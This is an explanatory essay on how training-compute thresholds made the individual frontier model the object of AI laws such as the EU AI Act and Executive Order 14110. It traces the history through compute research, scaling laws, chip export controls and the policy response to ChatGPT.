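# Why the individual frontier model became the unit of AI regulation

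## What a law about AI can take as its object

AI regulation is the set of binding rules by which governments try to limit the harm that AI does. Each rule has to apply to something, such as a practice (screening job applicants with software, for example), a product, a company or a computer chip. Between 2022 and 2024, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union began writing rules for individual, very large AI models, which they identified mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares the main definitions. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, as did a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The EU's AI Act set it at 10^25.

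These rules supplemented an older kind. The AI Act also bans certain practices, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Colorado enacted a law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted at least a dozen US states where legislators had proposed similar frameworks.

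The attention to models also did not produce licensing, which would bar anyone from training or releasing a model without the government's prior permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) raised licensing as a possibility, but neither the United States nor the EU has enacted it. As of December 2026, it is part of a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes that bill as in effect formalizing what the Trump administration already does, although the administration's executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out licensing.

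### Models, systems and the frontier

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the code that arranges and runs them. During training, the developer feeds in data and an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to improve the outputs. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use "model" to mean the parameters and source code, and "system" to mean everything beyond them, such as the interface through which customers reach the model and the calls it makes to other software. They concede that there is no common boundary between the two. By these definitions, ChatGPT is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. One model can be used in thousands of systems, from a hospital's note-taking tool to a bank's help desk.

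A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. EU law uses the similar category "general-purpose AI model", and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) show that generality is an awkward legal test. The Commission judged that it could not feasibly list the capabilities a model must have, so it settled on two indications: training that takes more than 10^23 operations, and the ability to generate language or to make images or video from text. Either can mislead, and the Commission allows for exceptions. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech falls outside the category.

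A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the leading edge of capability, which might therefore pose severe risks. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the question in 2023, noted that people use "frontier" both for the most advanced models at the moment and for any model above a certain level of risk. A model drops out of the first category as better ones arrive, but stays in the second however ordinary it has become. Anderljung and colleagues used the risk definition, and wrote of "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Toner and Fist thought the moving definition was more feasible, because the reason to watch the newest models is that so little is known about them. A fixed compute threshold blurs the two definitions, because it covers only the newest models at first but also covers models well behind them as training budgets grow.

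### Six units of regulation

Schuett (2019) argued in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that applying a law simply to "artificial intelligence" will not work. Existing definitions of AI include game-playing programs that need no regulation, and many rely on the word "intelligence", whose meaning is disputed. A good legal definition should also be practicable, meaning that someone with ordinary information can easily tell whether a case falls under it. Schuett recommended that lawmakers instead name particular technical approaches, applications or capabilities, a list that did not include the single trained model.

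Lawmakers have at least six units to choose from, and law outside AI offers a precedent of some kind for each. A rule about a use applies to something people do. Laws against identity fraud, for example, apply whether the fraudster writes the false application by hand or has a chatbot write it. A rule about a system applies to a finished product, as US drug approval does. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that its requirements attach to the individual drug, and to the manufacturer only through the drug. A rule about a model may be most like chemicals law, since a chemical, like a model, is an ingredient in many products. The US Toxic Substances Control Act, as Bullock and colleagues describe it, forbids anyone to manufacture a "new" substance without a license, where "new" means missing from a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps.

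The unit of bank supervision is the company. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, a bank holding company with $250 billion or more in assets faces stricter standards than a smaller one, whatever products it sells. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the contrast with drugs to how the risks arise. A pill seldom becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, while a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

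The export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s and early 2000s are a precedent for regulating hardware, but they also show how a technical threshold can become outdated. Officials defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still recommends controls on specialized AI chips, partly because they would let governments see who is able to build the most demanding models.

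The precedent for regulating a wider social process is less clear. The stated purpose of the bank supervision statute is to protect the financial stability of the United States, which is a property of the whole economy and not of any one bank. One provision covers relations between firms, requiring the Federal Reserve to stop a large bank from having credit exposure to any one outside company above 25 percent of the bank's capital and surplus. But supervisors still pursue stability by examining companies one at a time.

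### Trigger, addressee and duty

Debates about whether to "regulate models" or "regulate companies" often conflate a rule's trigger, addressee, and duty. The trigger is the fact that brings someone under the rule, the addressee is the person or organization that must obey and can be penalized, and the duty is what the addressee must do. Schuett draws part of this distinction by separating what a regulation covers from whom it covers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan draw another part by separating a rule's trigger from its substance. A law need not take the same object for all three, as four laws and bills show.

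| Law or bill | Trigger | Addressee | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank supervision | Assets of $250 billion or more | Bank holding company | Hold enough capital and liquid assets; plan for an orderly failure |
| Texas HB 1709 (2025 bill) | AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs | Developers, distributors and business users | Write risk plans and impact assessments |
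| US Executive Order 14110 | Developing a model above 10^26 operations | The developing company | Notify the government; report security measures and test results |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | A model above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | The model's provider | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |

If a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations and offers it in the EU, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk because the figure exceeds 10^25, though the company may contest this. The presumption is based on a fact about the model, but the resulting duties fall on the company. It must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that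 fails in these duties up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A law's duties can also extend beyond the model that triggers them. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favor entity-based regulation (regulation triggered by features of a company, such as its spending), describe a hybrid in which training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would subject all of a developer's risky activities to oversight. Such a law could cover practices that aren't properties of any model, such as how the developer vets its staff against sabotage or guards a valuable algorithm from foreign spies. The term "model-based regulation" is therefore ambiguous, because it can describe either the trigger or the duties.

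### How much computation is 10^26 operations?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

For a standard language model the Commission gives a short approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

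Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from what happens to each token. Running it forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

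6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about three times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, a thirtieth of the EU threshold for systemic risk, and roughly a three-hundredth of the American threshold of 10^26.

The same quantity can be worked out from the hardware side, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run in seconds, their peak speed and the share of that peak they actually reach. The A100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, has a peak of 312 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent of peak, 25,000 of them together perform

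25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second

They would have to run for about 32 million seconds, or just over a year, to reach 10^26. The same cluster would reach the EU's 10^25 in 37 days and could repeat the training of GPT-3 in just over a day. A single A100 would need about 25,000 years to reach 10^26. Bullock and colleagues estimated that a training run of that size cost more than $100 million in 2024, and that the most capable models of the time had used no more than about 5 × 10^25 operations. The executive order's threshold was therefore just above the compute used to train any model that existed when the order appeared.

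Training computation is easy to calculate once people agree on what to count, but they do not quite agree. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, because later adjustments usually added around 1 percent and developers repeat them many times. The AI Act also counts later training and the production of synthetic data, which are training examples generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 private examples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. It excludes safety testing and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Providers' estimates may be off by 30 percent, but training computation had been growing about fourfold a year, so an error of that size matters only for models near the threshold. Excluding the parent model matters more, because a small model can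 gain much of a large model's ability while its own computation count stays low.

### Why models?

Many worries about AI do not start with any particular model. Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives and relations among many actors, without any one accident or misuse. For example, rival firms may each shorten their testing for fear that the others will release first. Diffuse harm builds up from many actors' acts, each lawful or minor on its own, so nobody can point to any one act as the cause.

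A threshold at 10^26 operations covers little of this. Toner and Fist, who supported some regulation of frontier AI, warned that algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced systems, and that a policy confined to the frontier would neglect them. Uses, chips and companies each had advantages as the unit of regulation. People meet AI through its uses, and a legislature that regulates uses can build on existing law. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Companies have to carry out the duties whichever unit the law regulates. The model is an intermediate product that hardly any member of the public handles directly, and its boundaries are unclear enough that Heim and Koessler asked regulators to clarify them. The new rules of 2023 and 2024 nevertheless attached to models.

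Lawmakers may have focused on individual models partly because a state could see and measure a large model more easily than the alternatives. The few companies that built such models may have reinforced this focus by cooperating and by offering governments tests and commitments that applied to specific models. Timing could matter too, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew sudden political attention to AI just as proposals about models were becoming available. Lawmakers may also have chosen models partly by default, because there was no clear party to regulate and no legal tool ready for harms that arise from society-wide dynamics.

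## 2018 to 2022: laws about uses, and research that made models measurable

Before 2023, lawmakers mostly based AI rules on what people would use AI for. The most ambitious text was the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the first draft of the AI Act. It took its approach from product safety law, where a manufacturer's duties depend on what the product is for. It contained no rules for general-purpose models and no compute threshold.

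### Sorting AI by purpose

The Commission divided AI systems into four tiers of risk.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities; harmful subliminal manipulation | Ban |
| High | AI that controls a safety function in a medical device; software that ranks job applicants | Requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight; an assessment before sale |
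| Limited | Chatbots; deepfakes; emotion recognition | Duty to tell people that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Most other software, such as spam filters | No new duties |

A system was in the high-risk tier if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an independent check, or if it appeared on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Providers of listed systems could usually check their own compliance, and then had to register the systems in a public EU database. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft encouraged companies with systems in the minimal tier to adopt the high-risk requirements voluntarily, through codes of conduct.

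A system's tier depended largely on its "intended purpose", which the draft defined as the use the provider intended, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The same text-scoring program could therefore be high-risk if its maker sold it for grading university entrance exams and minimal-risk if sold for judging a poetry contest.

American legislators also first tried to regulate how AI was used. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022*, a bill in Congress, would have required large companies to assess the impact of automated systems that make "critical decisions" and to send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (Office of Representative Yvette D. Clarke, 2022) lists decisions about who goes to college, gets healthcare or gets a home as examples.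 Ten Democrats and no Republicans sponsored the Senate version, which went to the Commerce Committee in February 2022 and did not advance.

### A model with no fixed purpose

Outside developers had been building products on GPT-3 for most of a year when the Commission published its draft. A product that used the model to rank job applicants would have been high-risk, while one that used it to write advertisements would not, but GPT-3 itself had no single purpose to classify it by. The draft would have let the Commission extend the high-risk list, but only to systems intended for use in one of the eight areas.

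The testing rules had the same limit. Under Article 9 of the European Commission's draft, tests had to suit the system's intended purpose and did "not need to go beyond what is necessary to achieve that purpose". Providers also had to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only of systems already classed as high-risk. The duties could also fall on a company badly placed to carry them out. The draft required the training data of a high-risk system to be relevant, representative and free of errors, so a firm that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 might have had to answer for data that OpenAI had collected and the firm had never seen.

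The member states' governments first proposed leaving such models out of the Act. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text from that November, added an article under which general-purpose AI would have no intended purpose, and selling or using it would trigger none of the Act's requirements. EU lawmakers later reversed this position, but the concept of intended purpose still fits general-purpose AI badly. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to reduce their legal exposure.

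The American bill also failed to cover the model itself, but for a different reason. The impact assessments it required start from a decision about a person, and a general-purpose model is not used for such a decision until somebody builds it into a process.

If harm comes only from uses, none of this was a defect, because the hiring tool would still have faced the full requirements. The gap mattered to people who thought one flaw in a model could spread to many products at once, or that an individual could misuse a model for something no provider had intended.

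### Counting the computation behind one model

In the same years, researchers were making models measurable. The early landmark was OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute". It named three drivers of progress (algorithms, data and compute) and tracked compute because that was by far the easiest to quantify. OpenAI's researchers measured the total compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data center, because they thought that total was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models were. The later legal thresholds use the same quantity.

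OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) estimated the total operations used to train each model from the network's design or from the hardware, usually assuming that chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 operations. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program, the largest totals grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months.

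OpenAI also listed important results that had needed little compute. One was *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since. Training took about 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total, so anyone watching only the largest training runs would have missed it. In its advice to governments, OpenAI called for early work on safety and malicious use and suggested more public funding for academic research, but it did not propose a threshold.

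*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems dating from 1952 to 2022, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original trend. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, and about every 6 months after that for most systems. From late 2015, they identified a separate group of very large models that used 10 to 100 times more compute than others of their time, with compute doubling about every 10 months. Large corporations had trained these models, and the researchers presumed that bigger budgets explained the jump.

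The figure for the very large models was uncertain. It came from 16 models, which the researchers had picked by intuition and only afterwards justified with a statistical rule, and the uncertainty range ran from about 8 to 17 months. The growth rate determines how soon models reach a fixed threshold. The largest model in that group had used about 8 × 10^23 operations, which is seven doublings short of 10^26. At OpenAI's rate, models would close that gap in two years, and at the 10-month rate in almost six. By 2024, when Bullock and colleagues put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^25, developers had covered six of the seven doublings, so growth had been closer to the faster rate.

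### Scaling laws

A count of operations would be of little use to a regulator if it were unrelated to what a model can do. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) described part of that relationship. They trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. Loss measures prediction error, and is higher when a model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next.

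Loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. When the researchers divided a compute budget C in the best way between model size and data, the relation was

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. The pattern held across eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss. For this family of models, a researcher could predict the loss well from the amount of compute, without knowing the design.

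However, a lower loss does not translate directly into a particular ability. A government worried about biological weapons could use the curve to estimate how well next year's model would predict text, but not whether it could help anyone grow a pathogen. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, judges that loss correlates reasonably well with practical capabilities, but notes that models have also shown abilities nobody predicted.

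Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice.

The advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways. The most intuitive was to train models of many sizes, each with the same compute budget, and plot final loss against size. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too little data before the budget runs out, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. They repeated this for nine budgets. They attributed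 the disagreement partly to method, because Kaplan and colleagues had used one training schedule for all their runs, which made short runs look worse than necessary, and most of their models had been much smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction on a large scale. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Using about as much compute as Gopher had taken, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. That was more than 7 points above Gopher, and Chinchilla also did better on a wide range of other tasks.

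A threshold based on parameters would have caught Gopher and missed the better model, so compute was clearly a better measure for lawmakers than size. But a compute threshold would have treated the two models the same, even though one was plainly more capable. The scaling laws also describe only pre-training as developers did it at the time. As Caputo recounts, companies have since turned to other methods, such as having a model reason at length before it answers.

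### A staged release and a new name

OpenAI made the individual model a unit of safety policy before any government did. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. No law required this staged release. OpenAI decided how much to release based on what anyone could do with the model, which a rule based on intended purpose would not have addressed.

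Anxiety about GPT-2, which had less than a hundredth of the parameters of GPT-3, faded quickly. OpenAI's caution may have been excessive, but the episode set a pattern in which a developer evaluates a particular model before deciding whether to release it.

In August 2021, Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which gave such models a general name. They chose the term "foundation model" because other products are built on these models. They argued that reliance on a few such models was making AI more uniform, and that every product adapted from a foundation model could inherit its defects. This was a reason to examine the model itself as well as the hiring tool or chatbot built on it, because fixing a defect in the model might fix it in all of those products.

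### Chips as a policy lever

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licenses for exporting advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that had both a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second and a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a slower link. The rule did not cover the A800 until the department rewrote the conditions a year later.

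The controls were a national security measure against China. They covered chips with a specified property and applied mainly to exporters, but they drew on the premise behind the research on training compute, that no one can train the most capable models without large numbers of advanced chips. Caputo says they aimed to keep the semiconductors needed for massive training runs from US adversaries.

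### November 2022

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, a regulator who wanted to single out the largest models had a name for them and a number to rank them by. The developers were also easy to find. The five very large models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed for comparison came from Google, OpenAI, AI21 Labs, DeepMind, and a partnership between Microsoft and Nvidia, although Sevilla and colleagues' data also included large language models from China and South Korea.

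Some of the people who made models measurable went on to argue for rules based on those measurements. Lennart Heim, the second author of the compute trends study, later co-wrote the case for compute thresholds with Koessler. Markus Anderljung, who became the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, appears in the study's acknowledgments.

No jurisdiction appears to have had a law in force at that point that defined general-purpose or frontier models as a legal category. The AI Act was still a draft, and the American bill had stalled. China perhaps came closest, with rules in force since March 2022 that required some online services to file their recommendation algorithms with the government, but those rules covered a type of service. The measure had been public since 2018, yet the Commission wrote its 2021 draft without it, so being measurable was not enough to make models the unit of regulation.

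## November 2022 to November 2023: ChatGPT and the opening for new rules

Five years passed between OpenAI's analysis of training compute and the first government rule that used the measure. The political scientist John Kingdon offered a general explanation for such delays in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, about why the US federal government takes up some issues and ignores others.

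### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon described three largely independent streams of activity, which *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies to AI. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that government should deal with, often because of a focusing event such as a disaster, or because a statistic gets worse. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, which tend to survive if they look technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to adopt them. The political stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and changes in who governs. Occasionally the three meet and a policy window opens. Policy entrepreneurs, who have often spent years promoting a proposal, then have a short time to present it as a solution to the problem.

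The proposals are often older than the problem they eventually address. Kingdon adapted this idea from the "garbage can" model of organizations, in which people already have solutions and look for problems to apply them to. If Kingdon was right, a shock affects when a government acts, but what it does depends heavily on which proposals specialists have already worked out.

Schiff coded 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT. Officials often wrote about ethics, but they seldom turned their ethical worries into specific proposals, and the events and statistics they cited mostly concerned economic growth and rivalry with other countries. Schiff tentatively suggests that feasible proposals may have been lacking. Feasibility would later be a strength of the compute threshold.

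The framework is easier to apply to past events than to test, because a researcher has to judge whether a stream was "ready" and can usually find that it was if a policy followed. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) uses the framework to compare national strategies in the Gulf and finds a strong alignment of all three streams only in the United Arab Emirates, yet neighbors such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar also adopted AI strategies. Comparing places that experienced the same shock is a better test.

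### From a chatbot to a summit

ChatGPT was an unusual focusing event because most are disasters or scandals, while this was a free product that anyone could try and judge. Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4 and Google opened limited access to its chatbot Bard. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023), a count of news headlines, partly attributes the sharp rise in coverage between December and March to these launches. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10 percent. People who worried about the pace of AI could now point to the gap between two named models.

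Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, called on all labs to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but no leading lab announced a pause.

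The proposed pause used GPT-4 as its boundary, but the signatories gave no way to tell whether a model still in training would exceed it. Developers can measure most abilities only once a model exists, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so a lab that wanted to comply would have had to guess. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins. The signatories came close to proposing one when they quoted an OpenAI statement about limiting the growth of compute used for new models and asked for governments to track "large pools of computational capability". Their other requests had little to do with any particular model. They included watermarks to identify AI-generated content, liability for harm, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

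The next statement came on May 30, when the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, while Meta's leaders did not. In Kingdon's terms, the statement added only to the problem stream. It made extinction a respectable concern for ministers but didn't propose what to do about it.

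Others were making proposals. Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended licensing in testimony to a Senate committee. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed a fuller scheme. Leading developers also made voluntary commitments at the White House that month.

In November 2023, the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, attended by representatives of the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. Without setting a compute threshold, they defined the frontier mainly as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, but also included some narrow AI with harmful capabilities.

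A smaller group, without China, went further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, both before and after release. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute, which aimed first to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. Neither text was binding, but Britain now had a public body to examine individual models. No government had needed one while it thought about AI only in terms of uses.

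### How much attention changed

Researchers measured the change in the press, public opinion and legislatures. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from the six months before and the six months after the launch. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) compares two national surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) give annual counts for legislatures.

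| Measure | Earlier | Later | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles on AI per month (Ryazanov and colleagues) | 132 (before launch) | 842 (after launch) | Google searches of 18 popular English-language news sites |
| US adults more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August 2023) | National panel recruited by random sampling of addresses; 11,201 adults in 2023 |
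| AI bills proposed in Congress (Stanford HAI) | 88 (2022) | 181 (2023) | Annual count of federal bills |
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide (Stanford HAI) | 1,247 (2022) | 2,175 (2023) | Search for "artificial intelligence" on legislatures' websites |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI (Stanford HAI) | 18 (2022) | 131 (2023) | Annual count of witnesses |

Each of these figures has some weakness. Google may rank recent pages higher, which would exaggerate the rise in news articles. Pew's earlier survey took place after ChatGPT's release, so some of the shift in opinion may already have happened. The count of legislative mentions depends on the search. A later edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, gives 1,557 for 2023 instead of 2,175. The hearings are probably the best evidence for Kingdon's purposes, because committee time is scarce and a sevenfold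 rise is too large to be explained by how the hearings were counted.

The same data fit less well with the idea that the window was brief. Congressional committees still heard 102 witnesses on AI in 2025, and US states passed 150 AI laws that year, up from 49 in 2023. In Washington, the political stream changed direction while attention stayed high. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and federal policy turned toward removing restrictions.

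In Europe the shock had less effect on how politicians talked. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied narratives about AI in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the narratives hardly changed after ChatGPT, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German research institute CAIS. Members kept describing AI as something that coordinated regulation could govern. This is weak evidence against the idea that ChatGPT created an opening for new rules, since politicians can extend a law to new objects without changing how they talk about AI.

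In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, published by Tech Policy Press, Uuk of the Future of Life Institute recalls that the institute and others had pointed out the gap for general-purpose AI in August 2021. Uuk writes that ChatGPT made the gap "politically impossible to ignore". The institute had pressed for rules for general-purpose AI and has an interest in this version of events. Still, the Council's compromise text of November 2021 exempted general-purpose AI, which confirms that EU governments knew about the question a year before ChatGPT.

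### Italy and China

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted before any legislature did. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there. The news agency AGI's story *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reports that a breach on March 20 had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information.

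The authority's grounds came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), its later decision in the case, restates them. OpenAI appeared to have no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its algorithms, some of what ChatGPT stated about people was false, and OpenAI did not check users' ages although the service was meant for people over 13. The authority acted because personal data was being processed, and it addressed the company that decided how and why to process it. The model's power was irrelevant, since a much weaker chatbot that handled data in the same way would have broken the same rules.

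The GDPR also let the authority impose a temporary limit immediately, so it needed no new law. In Garante Privacy's April notice, *ChatGPT*, the authority offered to suspend the restriction if OpenAI made the required changes by April 30. OpenAI restored the service on April 28.

China's regulators built their new rules for generative AI on existing measures, including their registry of recommendation algorithms. On November 25, 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, they had also adopted rules on "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft on generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final version with six other regulators in July, as the Library of Congress's *China* (2023) describes, and the rules took effect on August 15.

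The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to providers that offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content, including through a programming interface. They don't cover research or a company's internal use. A firm could therefore train an enormous model and use it only in its own laboratories without having to comply, but a firm that offered a public chatbot running on a small model would have to.

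Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, keep forbidden political and other content out of the results, and protect users' personal information. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms in the registry. Some duties concern the model itself. When a service generates illegal content, for instance, the provider must stop it and correct the problem, including by training the model further. Regulators relaxed the rules between the April draft and the July final version. The law firm Han Kun Law (2023) noted that the final version was more tolerant of immature services and put more emphasis on encouraging development. Under the draft, for example, providers had to guarantee that their training data were accurate, while under the final version they must take effective measures to improve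 accuracy.

### What the window explains

Officials in all these places were reacting to the same product, and they used what they already had. The Garante had privacy law, and Beijing had its registry and a long-established system for controlling online content. In London and Washington, people who wanted new rules could draw on several years of research into large models and the compute behind them. ChatGPT's release explains why so much happened in 2023, but not why some governments made models the unit of regulation. That fits Kingdon's framework, but the framework does not explain why specialists had developed proposals about models.

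The comparison is limited because the Garante was enforcing a law and, unlike a legislature, could not have created a new unit of regulation. Italy and China also both joined the Bletchley Declaration, so they did not reject the frontier model as an object of concern. Their actions show that ChatGPT could lead to rules about other things, but it may still have influenced the choice of the frontier model as the unit of regulation.

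ChatGPT probably had some influence on the choice of the individual model as the unit of regulation. It came from one company's numbered series of models, so people outside the field could understand "more powerful than GPT-4" as a threshold. If the shock of 2022 had instead been a string of wrongful arrests caused by face recognition software, the research on training compute would still have existed, but its advocates would have found it much harder to connect to the problem. The opening for new rules therefore explains their timing better than the choice of unit.

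### Did extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Critics thought that attention in 2023 went to the wrong problem. The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Within days, several of them objected that the signatories were focusing on hypothetical future risks and ignoring current harms, such as worker exploitation and the spread of synthetic media. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued to European policymakers that powerful actors often amplify stories of utopia and catastrophe, and that the EU should concentrate on tangible risks.

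The best evidence against displacement comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation. Concern about present problems stayed high even among people who had just read the catastrophic warnings.

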